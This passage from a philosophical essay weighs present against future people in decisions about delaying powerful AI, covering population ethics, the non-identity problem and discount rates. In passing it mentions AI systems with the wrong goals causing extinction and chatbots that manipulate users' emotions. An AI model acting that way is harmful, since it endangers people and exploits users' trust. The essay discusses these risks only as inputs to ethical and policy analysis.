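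Loi and colleagues also suspect that futurists neglect dangers with complicated causes, although they accept that the extent of any such bias needs empirical research. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, weakened democracies could fail to cooperate, and the world might then be unable to deal with an existential threat. They think civilization is about as likely to collapse this way as through an AI system with the wrong goals. If they are right, a futurist should support much of AlgorithmWatch's work for the sake of later people.

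### The future as an excuse

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models, published a reply. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms that companies were already causing, including exploiting workers and taking people's data. They wanted regulators to make the companies transparent and accountable.

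AlgorithmWatch argues that the danger of superintelligence costs companies nothing in the near term. If superintelligence stays under control, they keep their profits, and if it destroys humanity, profits no longer matter. A company can therefore present itself as responsible by funding research on extinction, while avoiding responsibility for damage to the environment or for chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions.

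The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Loi and colleagues looked at vacancies at Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025 and found fewer research openings on societal impacts than on more speculative dangers, but vacancies in a single month are weak evidence of what a company spends overall. They also report that a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the funder had access to an important lawmaker, but not that the access changed what he did.

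The argument applies much better to safety research that lets development continue than to a one-year delay, which would cost a company a lot of revenue. It is also about whom to trust, and an executive who talks about extinction for selfish reasons may still be right about the danger.

Many people in the field share the underlying worry about corporate conduct. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent said the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than evil AI destroying humanity. Another thought people were wrong to attribute catastrophic risk to rogue AI when structural harms to society could slowly accumulate.

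### How much weight presentists give later people

Some presentists give later people no weight, some give them less, and some give them equal weight but doubt that we can help them. These differences matter in the case of the year's delay. Suppose again that the delay lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand, which saves 800,000 existing people in expectation, but that a million patients die because of it. Someone who gives later people no weight will reject the delay.

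When each later life counts for a tenth as much as a present one, the delay is worthwhile only if extinction would prevent at least 20 billion lives, instead of two billion. Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of future lives is far higher, at 100 trillion. At that estimate, a presentist would have to count a later life as less than a fifty-thousandth of a present one to reject the delay.

A doubter can reject the delay without any such discount. If a year's delay is as likely to raise the risk of extinction as to lower it, it can't be expected to save anyone, now or later, even though the patients would die. So, as with the choice between bednets and AI safety, a moderate discount changes little compared with whether later people count at all and whether we can help them. Someone who thinks the patients have rights against the delay may refuse to weigh the lives lost against the lives saved.

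Arrhenius distinguishes between people who exist now, people who will exist whatever we choose, and people who actually exist at some time. A baby due next month isn't alive when the government decides whether to delay the AI system, but will exist either way. It would be strange to ignore the baby's interests, and a presentist can count them while still giving no weight to people who may never live.

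Among the critics of AI, Loi and colleagues clearly accept that future people matter and that we should take steps to ensure a decent world for them. They object to the calculations that longtermists build on those claims, but they don't say how much weight later people should get. Crawford's complaint about distraction and the "Stochastic Parrots" reply don't depend on how much later people count, so neither is evidence of agreement with Narveson.

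### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 it became common to argue that fears about AI's future distract from its present harms. *Big bang, low bar* describes a *Nature* editorial from that year which told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. A committee of Britain's House of Lords likewise warned that exaggerated fears about threats to human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The argument still appears in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reports the view of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

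Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

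The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms. "Significant" means statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
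| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction claim, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Whichever headlines they had read, people in that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They thought the two kinds of harm would have a similar impact if they occurred.

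This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, which the control group had also lived through. Participants also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of risk. They could rate both nine out of ten, but a funder can't give the same million dollars to two projects.

Crawford's complaint was about money and conferences, and AlgorithmWatch's is about lawmakers and research funding. The experiments measured none of these, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also concludes that they leave open the questions about funding and regulatory attention. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. To show that this took money from work on present harms, they would need to know where it would have gone otherwise.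 A donor worried about extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics, in which case work on biased software would have received no more than it did.

Lawmakers can't expand their time as easily as donors can expand their budgets, so distraction seems more plausible in a legislature. But fear of extinction might also persuade lawmakers to regulate an industry they would otherwise have left alone. Finding out which happens would require tracking what legislatures and funders do as extinction risk gains attention.

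### Equality and racial bias

Baum's appeal to equality is also a reply to presentists like Crawford who oppose racial bias. If a person's race doesn't make their life matter less, it is hard to see why their date of birth should.

A presentist can answer that opposing discrimination means insisting on equal treatment, not maximising a total. Biased software treats a black defendant worse than a white one in the same position, but a government that corrects the software before funding AI safety doesn't treat anyone born in 2080 as an inferior. Loi and colleagues similarly deny that equal moral worth turns into a quantity that can "swamp current duties". Narveson could add that a child who is never conceived isn't a victim of unequal treatment, because there is no such child.

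These answers explain how someone can believe in equality and still refuse to let trillions of possible lives decide every question. They don't justify neglecting people who will exist anyway and will live with the institutions we leave them. A presentist who gives those people less weight needs another reason, most obviously our special ties to our contemporaries. But that reason is awkward for anyone who objects to the courts because they favour one group over another.

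## Do people who may never exist have interests that count?

Most of the people who might live in the 22nd century are possible people, because whether they ever exist depends on what governments, companies and couples do before then. Derek Parfit saw that this makes it hard to explain what is wrong with a policy that leaves them badly off, a difficulty philosophers call the non-identity problem.

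### How a delay changes who exists

Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains, parents who had conceived a few months or even a split second later would very probably have had a different child.

Suppose a government must choose between letting a company release a powerful AI system now and holding it back for ten years. If the government waits, an accountant keeps her job, doesn't retrain in another city, and never meets the man she would have married there. Couples who would have met anyway come home at different hours and conceive on different days, so they have different children. Those children find different partners, and the differences spread. After a century or two, almost nobody alive under one policy would have lived under the other. Parfit made the same point about the past by asking how many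 of us would exist if nobody had invented railways and cars.

Now suppose the early release does lasting damage. The people of 2200 live at a welfare level of 4, where zero is a life that is neither good nor bad. If the government had waited, the people of 2200 would have lived at level 9. Maria, who lives in 2200, would never have existed if the government had waited. Her life is worth living, so she is mistaken if she complains that the government's haste left her worse off. The same goes for nearly everyone she knows. The release also brought early cures to people alive now. If one outcome is worse than another only when it is worse for someone, it is hard to object to the release.

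Most philosophers find this incredible, but David Boonin accepts it. He thinks we misjudge such cases because low welfare is usually a sign that someone has been made worse off, and we forget that here it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers have had this distinction clearly in mind since Parfit and still think it wrong to use up resources that later generations will need. Parfit himself did not want his puzzle to make anyone careless, and *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* (2020) reports his suggestion that people who discuss social policy should perhaps act as if they had never noticed it.

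Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand him over as a slave for $50,000. The child's life is worth living, and he would not exist without the contract, yet what the couple did is outrageous. Some philosophers conclude that a choice can wrong a person without making her worse off. On this view, someone who grows up under an AI-backed dictatorship could object that it violates her rights, even if she would not exist without the events that produced it.

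### Four answers and one set of numbers

People who add up welfare to compare policies can give at least four answers about whose welfare to include:

- **Existing people only.** The government counts those alive on the day it decides.
- **Everyone certain to exist.** It also counts people not yet born who will exist whichever policy it chooses, such as a baby due next month.
- **The asymmetry.** It counts everyone certain to exist, and it counts possible people's misery against a policy but not their happiness in its favour.
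- **The total view.** It counts everyone who would ever live, in full.

The table gives invented totals for each group. Existing people do better if the release brings cures early, while children already on the way would benefit more from a safer system released later. Delay leads to a larger future population, with more happy lives and more miserable ones. Different possible people would exist under each policy.

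| Group | Release now | Delay ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people | 10 | 8 |
| Not yet born but certain to exist | 3 | 6 |
| Possible people with happy lives | 10 | 30 |
| Possible people with miserable lives | −1 | −4 |

Adding up the rows that each answer includes gives these results:

| Whose welfare counts | Release now | Delay ten years | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people only | 10 | 8 | Release |
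| Everyone certain to exist | 13 | 14 | Delay |
| The asymmetry | 12 | 10 | Release |
| The total view | 22 | 40 | Delay |

The verdict reverses at each step, even though everyone agrees on the facts. The views would agree more if the numbers were different. For instance, if the delay also helped existing people, only the asymmetry could still favour the release, because the delay would lead to more miserable lives.

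### Counting only the living, or only those sure to be born

*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* notes that if only present people matter morally, near-term AI may have the most morally important effects, because the effects of later AI matter less or not at all. This view gives no weight to the misery of people born later. If the release condemned babies born next month to torment, and the 3 in the table became −100, the scores for existing people would still be 10 against 8. The verdict would also depend on the date of the decision. A government that reconsidered a year later would have to count the children born in the meantime, even though their prospects had not changed.

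Including everyone certain to exist solves that problem for the babies, but whether a person's welfare counts then depends on which policies are available. Suppose a child's parents will conceive him next week whether or not the government releases the system, so his welfare counts. Then an adviser proposes a third policy, an emergency shutdown of data centres tonight, which would disrupt his parents' week and could prevent his conception. He is no longer certain to exist, so his welfare no longer counts, even in the comparison between the two original policies.

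Counting everyone who will actually exist would avoid this, but then the government couldn't know whose welfare matters until it had decided, because its decision determines who will exist. If it counts only those certain to exist, hardly anyone in 2200 qualifies, so the policy could leave that whole generation in misery without any objection on their behalf.

### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

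Maria's case is easy on the total view, because a population at level 9 is better than an equally large one at level 4, whoever belongs to it. The view is more problematic when the size of the population also changes.

On the total view, a population of two trillion people at welfare level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, is better than a population of ten billion people at level 100. The first has a total of two trillion units of welfare and the second has one trillion. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers still find it repugnant, though some argue that it isn't, or that nearly every credible theory implies some version of it.

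The total view also implies that people alive now should sacrifice a great deal. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, imagines a future with 100 billion billion flourishing lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of that future is worth 100 billion lives in expectation, more than ten times the eight billion people now alive. Replacing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction with an equal chance of that future would therefore justify destroying all the wellbeing of everyone now alive.

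Attempts to repair the view have created new problems. If we maximise average welfare instead, it is wrong to have a very happy child whenever everyone else is even happier. Another proposal counts a life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some critical level. Suppose that level is 2. Then adding 100 people at level 1 lowers the value of the world by 100, while adding one person in agony at level −50 lowers it by 52. The proposal therefore implies that it is better to create the person in agony than the 100 people whose lives are worth living. Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the sadistic conclusion.

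### Arrhenius's impossibility results

These failures may not be a matter of bad luck. A simplified argument, a version of what philosophers call the mere addition paradox, shows how reasonable steps lead to trouble:

1. One person lives at level 5. We add a second person at level 1, who is glad to be alive and takes nothing from the first. This doesn't seem to make things worse.
2. We then give both people 4. Their total rises from 6 to 8 and the inequality disappears, which seems to be an improvement.
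3. So two people at 4 seem better than one person at 5.
4. We repeat the process, doubling the population each time. Two more people at level 1 join, and all four move to 2.6. Four more join, and all eight move to 1.9.

If we continue in this way, we reach an enormous population whose lives are barely better than level 1. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that the steps can be combined.

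In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) proved more generally that any theory that ranks outcomes by people's welfare and meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. In a later chapter, *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), he replaces the requirement to avoid the repugnant conclusion with a weaker and more intuitive one. He thinks the resulting theorem casts doubt on whether a satisfactory population ethics exists.

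The proofs rest on assumptions that some philosophers reject, such as that we can get from any welfare level to any other in a finite number of slight steps. Someone who denies this could say that no number of barely good lives is as good as one excellent life, and so satisfy all of Arrhenius's conditions. But Thornley argues in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* that similar theorems hold without the assumption once we compare uncertain prospects. Knutsson makes the more basic objection that not every theory is unsatisfactory, and points out that people's verdicts depend on background ideas such as whether one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering.

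The theorems mean that someone who rejects the total view because of the repugnant conclusion should expect to accept something else that seems wrong. They do not show that all four answers are equally bad.

### Why would misery count and happiness not?

The asymmetry matches what many people think about having children. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) imagines one button that would create Eve, who would live happily for 60 years, and another that would create Zeke, who would suffer for 60 years. Zeke would have a very strong complaint if somebody pressed his button, but if nobody pressed Eve's, she would never exist to complain.

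This explanation is open to doubt. If never existing is not worse for Eve than a happy life, it is hard to see how never existing could be better for Zeke than a miserable life, since there would be no Zeke to benefit. The asymmetry is popular among non-utilitarians, but Bykvist and Campbell (2025) say in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* that an adequate theoretical defence of it has been surprisingly difficult to find.

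The best-known attempt is by Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*. He blames the difficulty on the idea that wellbeing is something to promote, so that more of it is always a goal. He thinks our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existence, and he compares having children to making promises, as Narveson had done. We can follow the rule "if you make a promise, keep it" by keeping a promise or by never making one. In the same way, we can follow the rule "if you create someone, make sure she has a good life" by having a happy child or no child. We break it only by creating someone whose life goes badly. Frick claims his theory can also deal with the non-identity problem.

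Bykvist and Campbell think this account is more plausible than earlier ones, though they also criticise it. Aaron (2022) argues that promising and the other proposed analogies don't do what defenders of the asymmetry need them to. A forum post, *Against Conditional Beneficence*, argues that Frick confuses two distinctions when he separates reasons that concern states of the world from reasons that concern people. The promise analogy seems to describe the asymmetry well but is less convincing as a justification for it. Many people think an empty universe would be missing something, but hardly anyone thinks that about a world where people have made few promises.

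### Does the asymmetry favour extinction?

If the misery of possible people counts and their happiness doesn't, it may seem best for humanity to die out. Among billions of future people, some would surely be miserable, and under this asymmetry the happy lives of the rest don't appear to make up for that. Nils Holtug drew this conclusion, and the worked table has the same problem. Release wins by 12 to 10 largely because delay leads to more people, a few of whom suffer.

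Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, replies that Holtug assumes a bad thing plus a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing, which defenders of the asymmetry have an independent reason to deny. Suppose we add a person at level 1 to a world with one person at level 5. On the defenders' view, the result is neither better nor worse than the original world, nor exactly as good. Moving both people to level 4 is then an improvement, so the world with two people at 4 can't be worse than the original. Yet it differs from the original only in that the first person has lost a unit, which is bad, and a second person has been added, which is neutral.

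Mogensen shows that good lives can offset bad ones in the same way. Adding two people at level 1 is neutral. Moving one of them to −1 and the other to 5 is plausibly an improvement, because the total rises. So adding one miserable person and one happy person doesn't have to make the world worse. The same idea blocks the chain of small steps towards the repugnant conclusion, since two people at 4 are no longer better than one at 5. But it also leaves us unable to rank many of the outcomes we most want to compare.

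Thomas turns a similar idea into a rule for choosing. The happiness of possible people can cancel a reason for or against a policy, but it can't create a reason of its own. In the worked table, people certain to exist give the government a reason of strength 1 to delay. The miserable lives give it a reason of strength 3 to release, because release leads to 3 fewer units of misery. That leaves a net reason of strength 2 to release. Delay has 20 more units of possible happiness, more than enough to cancel that reason, so the government may choose either policy.

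On a stricter version of the rule, possible happiness can cancel only possible misery. The happy lives then cancel the reason of strength 3 but not the reason of strength 1, so the government must delay. The asymmetry can thus lead to three different verdicts on the same numbers, depending on how its defender treats happy lives that accompany miserable ones.

### Is there a duty to make later people happier?

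None of this helps Maria, whose life is good but who could have been replaced by a different, happier person. Mogensen (2019), in *Staking our future*, argues that raising the average welfare of later people may be the best thing we can do and still not be a duty. Rhys Southan's summary of the paper gives the example of Hiroko, who will be equally content whatever she chooses. She is permitted to have a mildly happy child rather than none, and to have no child rather than an extremely happy one. If she could choose among all three options, and the two possible children were different people, it is hard to see why having the mildly happy child would become wrong.

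Mogensen relies on a distinction between reasons that require an action and reasons that only justify it. Rescuing a stranger at great risk to yourself may justify breaking an important promise, even though you aren't required to attempt the rescue. Similarly, a better future might justify the government in holding back the AI system, and perhaps even in neglecting some duties to people alive now, without requiring it to do so. This is a serious challenge to Greaves and MacAskill's argument, because they claim that we ought to improve the far future. But the challenge applies only to making good lives better, so it doesn't justify a policy that makes later lives bad.

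Pummer thinks a person-affecting view can support a stronger duty than Mogensen allows. He imagines Amy, whose life would contain 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. Her life is well worth living, but she could still count those six months against being created. If the people of 2200 would suffer more after an early release than the different people who would exist after a delay, the government could have a duty to delay, even though all of them would be glad to be alive. This argument would not apply if Maria's generation only missed out on some joys.

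### Thomas on risk and the long term

The asymmetry is hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain, as they are for governments. One natural rule is to minimise the harm we expect to cause, but Thomas thinks this is far too strict. Suppose a coin toss will settle how Eve's life goes. She gets a splendid life at level 100 if the coin lands heads or tails, and a slightly bad one at −1 if it lands on its edge. The rule forbids creating Eve, because creating her carries a tiny expected harm and not creating her harms nobody. Thomas suggests instead that we may create people whose lives will be good in expectation, but don't have to.

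Another problem is that comparing three or more policies in pairs can lead in a circle. In one of Thomas's examples, Adam lives alone with a welfare level of 100 under the first policy. Under the second, he and two additional people each have 105. Under the third, Adam has 95 and the other two have 125 each. The second seems better than the first, since Adam gains and the others have good lives. The third seems better than the second, since the same people exist and their total welfare rises from 315 to 345. But the first may seem better than the third, because Adam loses 5 and nobody had to create the other two. Thomas borrows a method from voting theory that breaks such circles by comparing the strength of the reasons at each step.

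He then applies four versions of the asymmetry to three options:

- The status quo probably leads to a great future, with small and equal chances of extinction and of a drab future, in which lives are barely worth living on average.
- Removing the extinction risk replaces extinction with a great future, at some cost to people alive now.
- Changing trajectory replaces the drab future with a great one, at the same cost.

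All four versions rule out the status quo. Two permit either of the other options, and two require changing trajectory. Two of the four reject the status quo because of the miserable people in the drab future, who could far outnumber everyone alive today even if most lives there were good. On the other two, we should prefer happier people to an equal number of different, less happy ones, and changing trajectory replaces the drab population with a happier one of the same size. None of the four requires people to pay for removing the extinction risk, because the asymmetry includes no duty to create happy lives.

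This result depends on Thomas's assumptions that the expected misery in the drab future is greater than the loss to people now, and that removing the extinction risk and changing trajectory produce equal expected welfare. He also mentions, but tentatively rejects, a version of one of the four theories that would require the status quo.

### Extinction and lasting misery

Someone who denies any duty to create happy people loses much of the futurist case against extinction. In Greaves and MacAskill's main calculation for AI safety, nearly all the expected lives saved belong to people who would never exist if humanity died out. Extinction would still be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, and it could also be bad for reasons unrelated to welfare. Pummer accepts that there is moral pressure to prevent extinction, and denies only that the happiness of possible people is a source of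 that pressure.

The worked table shows the contrast with misery. Suppose the release leads humanity to die out peacefully after everyone certain to exist has lived out their life as before. On the total view, the release now scores 13 and delay scores 40. But under the more permissive of Thomas's rules, the government may still choose either.

Suppose instead that the release leads to a lasting dictatorship, with no happy lives among the possible people and a total of −20 from miserable ones. Delay is now better for people certain to exist, and it also leads to less misery and more happiness among possible people. Since release is better in none of these respects, both versions of Thomas's rule require the government to delay. On the simple asymmetry, delay scores 10 and release scores −7. Only someone who gives possible people no weight at all can ignore what happens to them under the dictatorship.

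In a talk on his paper, Thomas concluded that a great many views would support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives, even if the present generation had to make some sacrifice. A presentist who agrees with Narveson that nobody gains by being born could therefore still accept waiting longer for a cure if the delay prevented a permanent AI dictatorship.

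## Should benefits count for less because they come later?

Someone can take the total view, counting every possible person in full, and still care little about the people of 2200 if they think welfare counts for less the later it comes. Economists who advise governments routinely discount future benefits for several reasons, but only one of those reasons implies that later people matter less.

### The Ramsey rule

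Economists often set the discount rate with a formula they call the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

The discount rate, r, is the percentage of value a benefit loses for each year we have to wait for it. At 3%, £103 next year is worth £100 now. The other symbols are:

- **δ (delta)**, the rate of pure time preference, or the discount for lateness alone.
- **g**, the yearly growth of consumption per person, or how fast people get richer.
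- **η (eta)**, which measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich.

If consumption grows by 2% a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich as we are. With η at 1, an extra pound will do them about a seventh as much good as it would do us. That is a sensible reason not to take money from people today to enrich wealthier people in the future, but it isn't a reason to care less about whether those future people die. The *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the UK Treasury, explains that British officials discounted health benefits at 1.5% a year when the standard rate was 3.5%, on the grounds that the wealth effect, ηg, was not relevant to health.

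So when lives are at stake, the dispute is mainly about δ.

### How a small rate shrinks the future

At a constant discount rate δ, a life t years away counts for 1/(1 + δ)^t of a present life. The table shows how this discounting changes Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of 100 trillion future people. For illustration, it assumes 100 million births a year for a million years and a catastrophe that would otherwise happen now. The last column keeps Greaves and MacAskill's main assumptions about AI safety.

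| Pure time preference | One life 100 years away | One life 500 years away | Everyone born more than 100 years from now | Far-future lives saved per $100 of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100 trillion | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 90 billion | 0.09 |
| 0.5% | 0.6 | 1/12 | 12 billion | 0.012 |
| 3% | 1/19 | 1/2,600,000 | 170 million | 0.0002 |

Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100, so on these assumptions AI safety loses its advantage once the discount rate δ passes about 0.3%. The calculation counts every possible person, happy or miserable, so this result doesn't depend on population ethics. A rate that low would hardly affect a ten-year plan, but it shrinks the value of far-future benefits enough to make bednets the better use of the money.

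Pure time preference reduces the weight of the near future much less. In the earlier example, a million patients die because of a year's delay, which is worthwhile if extinction would prevent more than two billion later lives. Even discounted at 3% a year, the later lives add up to about 3.3 billion, nearly all of them in the next hundred years, so the delay is still narrowly worthwhile. A presentist who relies on δ alone therefore still has to count people living in 2080, even if those living in 3000 can be dismissed.

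### Stern and Nordhaus on climate change

Economists had a similar argument about climate change. In 2006 Nicholas Stern, in a review for the British government, set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. The American economist William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5%, η at 2 and growth at about 2%, which gives 5.5%. Stern called for immediate deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus favoured a policy that started gently and tightened over time.

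Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide avoided today prevents £1,000 of damage in 100 years. That benefit is worth about £250 now at Stern's rate and less than £5 at Nordhaus's. Pure time preference (δ) accounts for only about a third of the gap between the two rates. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ and kept his other numbers, his rate would still have been 4.1%, and the same benefit would have been worth about £18. The rest of the disagreement was about how rich later people would be and how much that should matter.

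Nordhaus and Stern also disagreed about how to choose a discount rate. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) describes two dominant methods, one based on market prices and the other on ethics. Nordhaus chose values that fitted the returns people actually earn on investments, whereas Stern asked how a government ought to treat later generations.

The disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus offers only some hope that agreeing on the facts could settle the AI dispute. Better growth forecasts could have brought Stern and Nordhaus closer together, but they would do little for two people who disagree about δ and are comparing deaths now with deaths in 2200.

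### Objections to pure time preference

Ramsey himself rejected the discounting that δ represents in the Ramsey rule. He thought it ethically indefensible to value later enjoyments less than earlier ones just because they come later, and he blamed the practice on a weak imagination.

Parfit wrote about energy policy, where one danger is that radiation escapes and kills people long after a government has made its decision. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today outweighs two million deaths in 500 years. A government that applied this rate could choose a waste storage site that would later kill two million people in order to save one worker's life now. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Parfit ask how you would feel if you had to die of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra had once wanted an extra helping of dessert.

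Most people think that remote effects matter less, and Parfit (1983), in *Energy policy and the further future*, tries to explain why. Remote effects are often less certain, later people may be richer, and money has an opportunity cost, since £1 invested at 3% grows to £19 in a century and could compensate someone for a later loss. Parfit accepts that these considerations can matter, but he wants us to apply each one only where it holds, instead of using a single discount for time. Some distant effects are quite predictable, such as how radioactive a given store of waste will be. The argument from opportunity cost fails for benefits like health, because nobody can invest a year of good health and get back more years later.

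Parfit seems right about this. Once we have allowed for uncertainty, wealth and investment, it is hard to say what the date itself adds.

### Impatience, saving and partiality

One argument for a positive δ is that people prefer good things sooner, a preference partly reflected in market interest rates. But a man who would rather have his holiday this year is making a choice about his own life. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) argues that this gives us some reason to respect impatience within a life, but not between generations, because different people gain and lose. Market interest rates also don't reflect the preferences of people in 2200, who can't bid in today's markets.

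A more serious argument is that a rate near zero would require people now to save far too much. Suppose that all income comes from capital with a fixed return of 4%. A society that follows the Ramsey rule saves until its discount rate equals that return:

4% = δ + ηg, so g = (4% − δ)/η

A society that earns a 4% return on its wealth has to reinvest a share g/4% of its income to make that wealth grow at rate g. With Stern's values for δ and η, g is 3.9%, so the society saves 97.5% of its income, which is absurd. Partha Dasgupta made this kind of objection to Stern. Raising δ to 1.5% lowers saving to 62.5%, but leaving δ at 0.1% and raising η to 2 lowers it further, to about 49%. The model leaves out wages and technical progress, and adding them would lower all of these figures. So the absurd result is at least as much a reason to give more weight to the poor as to give less weight to the future.

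Parfit also replies that if morality would otherwise demand too much of us, we can limit the sacrifices it demands. A discount rate is a poor substitute for such a limit, because it also permits us to do great harm to later people when we could avoid it with very little sacrifice.

The third argument is Arrow's appeal to partiality, which Stern, as Mogensen reports, called the "only ethical argument for positive δ that has some traction". Parfit had objected that although our concern may fade from children to grandchildren to great-grandchildren, it shouldn't fade to nothing, since we owe something even to strangers. He had also objected that partiality doesn't excuse grave harm. For example, a parent may feed their own child before someone else's but may not poison the other child to do it.

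Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, responds to both objections and finds further limitations in what he calls discounting for kinship. He thinks these limitations largely disappear when a decision concerns the global community as a whole, as with climate change. This may be because, for humanity as a whole, the next generation is its children and the one after that its grandchildren. Decisions about very powerful AI would also concern everyone.

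Even if Mogensen is right, partiality may not justify discounting later people as heavily as presentists need. A constant discount rate shrinks the weight of later people forever, whereas concern for kin plausibly levels off, since someone born in 2900 is hardly more of a stranger to us than someone born in 2800. If the weight never fell below a thousandth, 100 trillion future people would count for at least as much as 100 billion present ones, and AI safety would still beat bednets on Greaves and MacAskill's main assumptions.

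### What experts recommend and what Britain does

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on long-term discounting. The discount rates they recommended ranged from 0% to 10%, with an average of 2.27% and a median of 2%. More than three-quarters were comfortable with 2%, and over 90% found some rate between 1% and 3% acceptable.

This agreement is about r, not δ. Someone who sets δ at zero, η at 1.25 and growth at 1.6% also arrives at 2%. Most of the experts did not follow the simple Ramsey rule, so we can't infer their views on future people from the rates they recommended.

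Freeman and Groom, two of the four researchers behind that survey, ran another for their 2026 review. Its respondents also supported a rate of around 2% before any allowance for a project's risk, and strongly favoured rates that decline over time. Freeman and Groom consider both 0% and 0.5% plausible rates of pure time preference. They recommend keeping Britain's 0.5%, but admit that good evidence on the public's preferences is scarce.

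The British government has since lowered its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. The two rates break down as follows:

| Component | Old rate | Review's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wealth effect | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
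| Allowance for rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Rounding, after comparison with other evidence | none | +0.125% |
| Risk | 1% | 1% |
| **Total** | **3.5%** | **3%** |

Only a sixth of the new 3% rate is pure time preference, so the rate is not an official view that a child born in a century matters a nineteenth as much as one born today.

The review also recommends a starting rate of 1.5% for what it calls social insurance projects, which pay off most when society is doing badly. Its examples include preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks, and work to prevent an AI catastrophe seems to qualify. Both this rate and the standard one decline in steps over time. Under the recommended schedules, a benefit 100 years away counts for about a third as much as a present one if it comes from a social insurance project, and about a thirteenth as much if it comes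 from a standard project.

Discount rates decline for more distant benefits because nobody knows the right rate. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. A benefit 100 years away then has an average weight of 0.21, the same as under a single rate of 1.6%. At 500 years the equivalent rate is 1.1%, because the 3% case adds almost nothing to the average. Beyond 125 years, Freeman and Groom would drop standard rates and have officials analyse welfare directly. They would do the same for projects so large that they might change the economy's growth rate, as very powerful AI might.

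### Discounting for the chance of extinction

An impartial futurist can value everyone equally and still discount later benefits, because humanity might go extinct before they arrive. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the next 100 years, so a benefit planned for 2126 is worth about 90% of what it would be if survival were certain. This is why Stern set δ at 0.1% rather than zero.

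Parfit would object that we should adjust for how likely an event is, not for when it happens. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends this general kind of discount against him, arguing that it is rational to allow for outcomes that an economic model leaves out. It also finds that the resulting rates tend to be lower than those based on people's behaviour. The two positions seem compatible as long as the rate tracks the danger. It is unclear whether Britain's old 1% rate for risk did so, since Freeman and Groom say it was assumed to combine existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. If all of it had been extinction risk, humanity would have had a 37% chance of lasting another century.

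A discount for the risk of extinction is easy to misuse in two ways. If an estimate of the future population already allows for extinction, applying the discount as well counts the same risk twice. And a fixed discount rate can't be used to judge a policy meant to reduce that risk, because the rate would fall if the policy worked.

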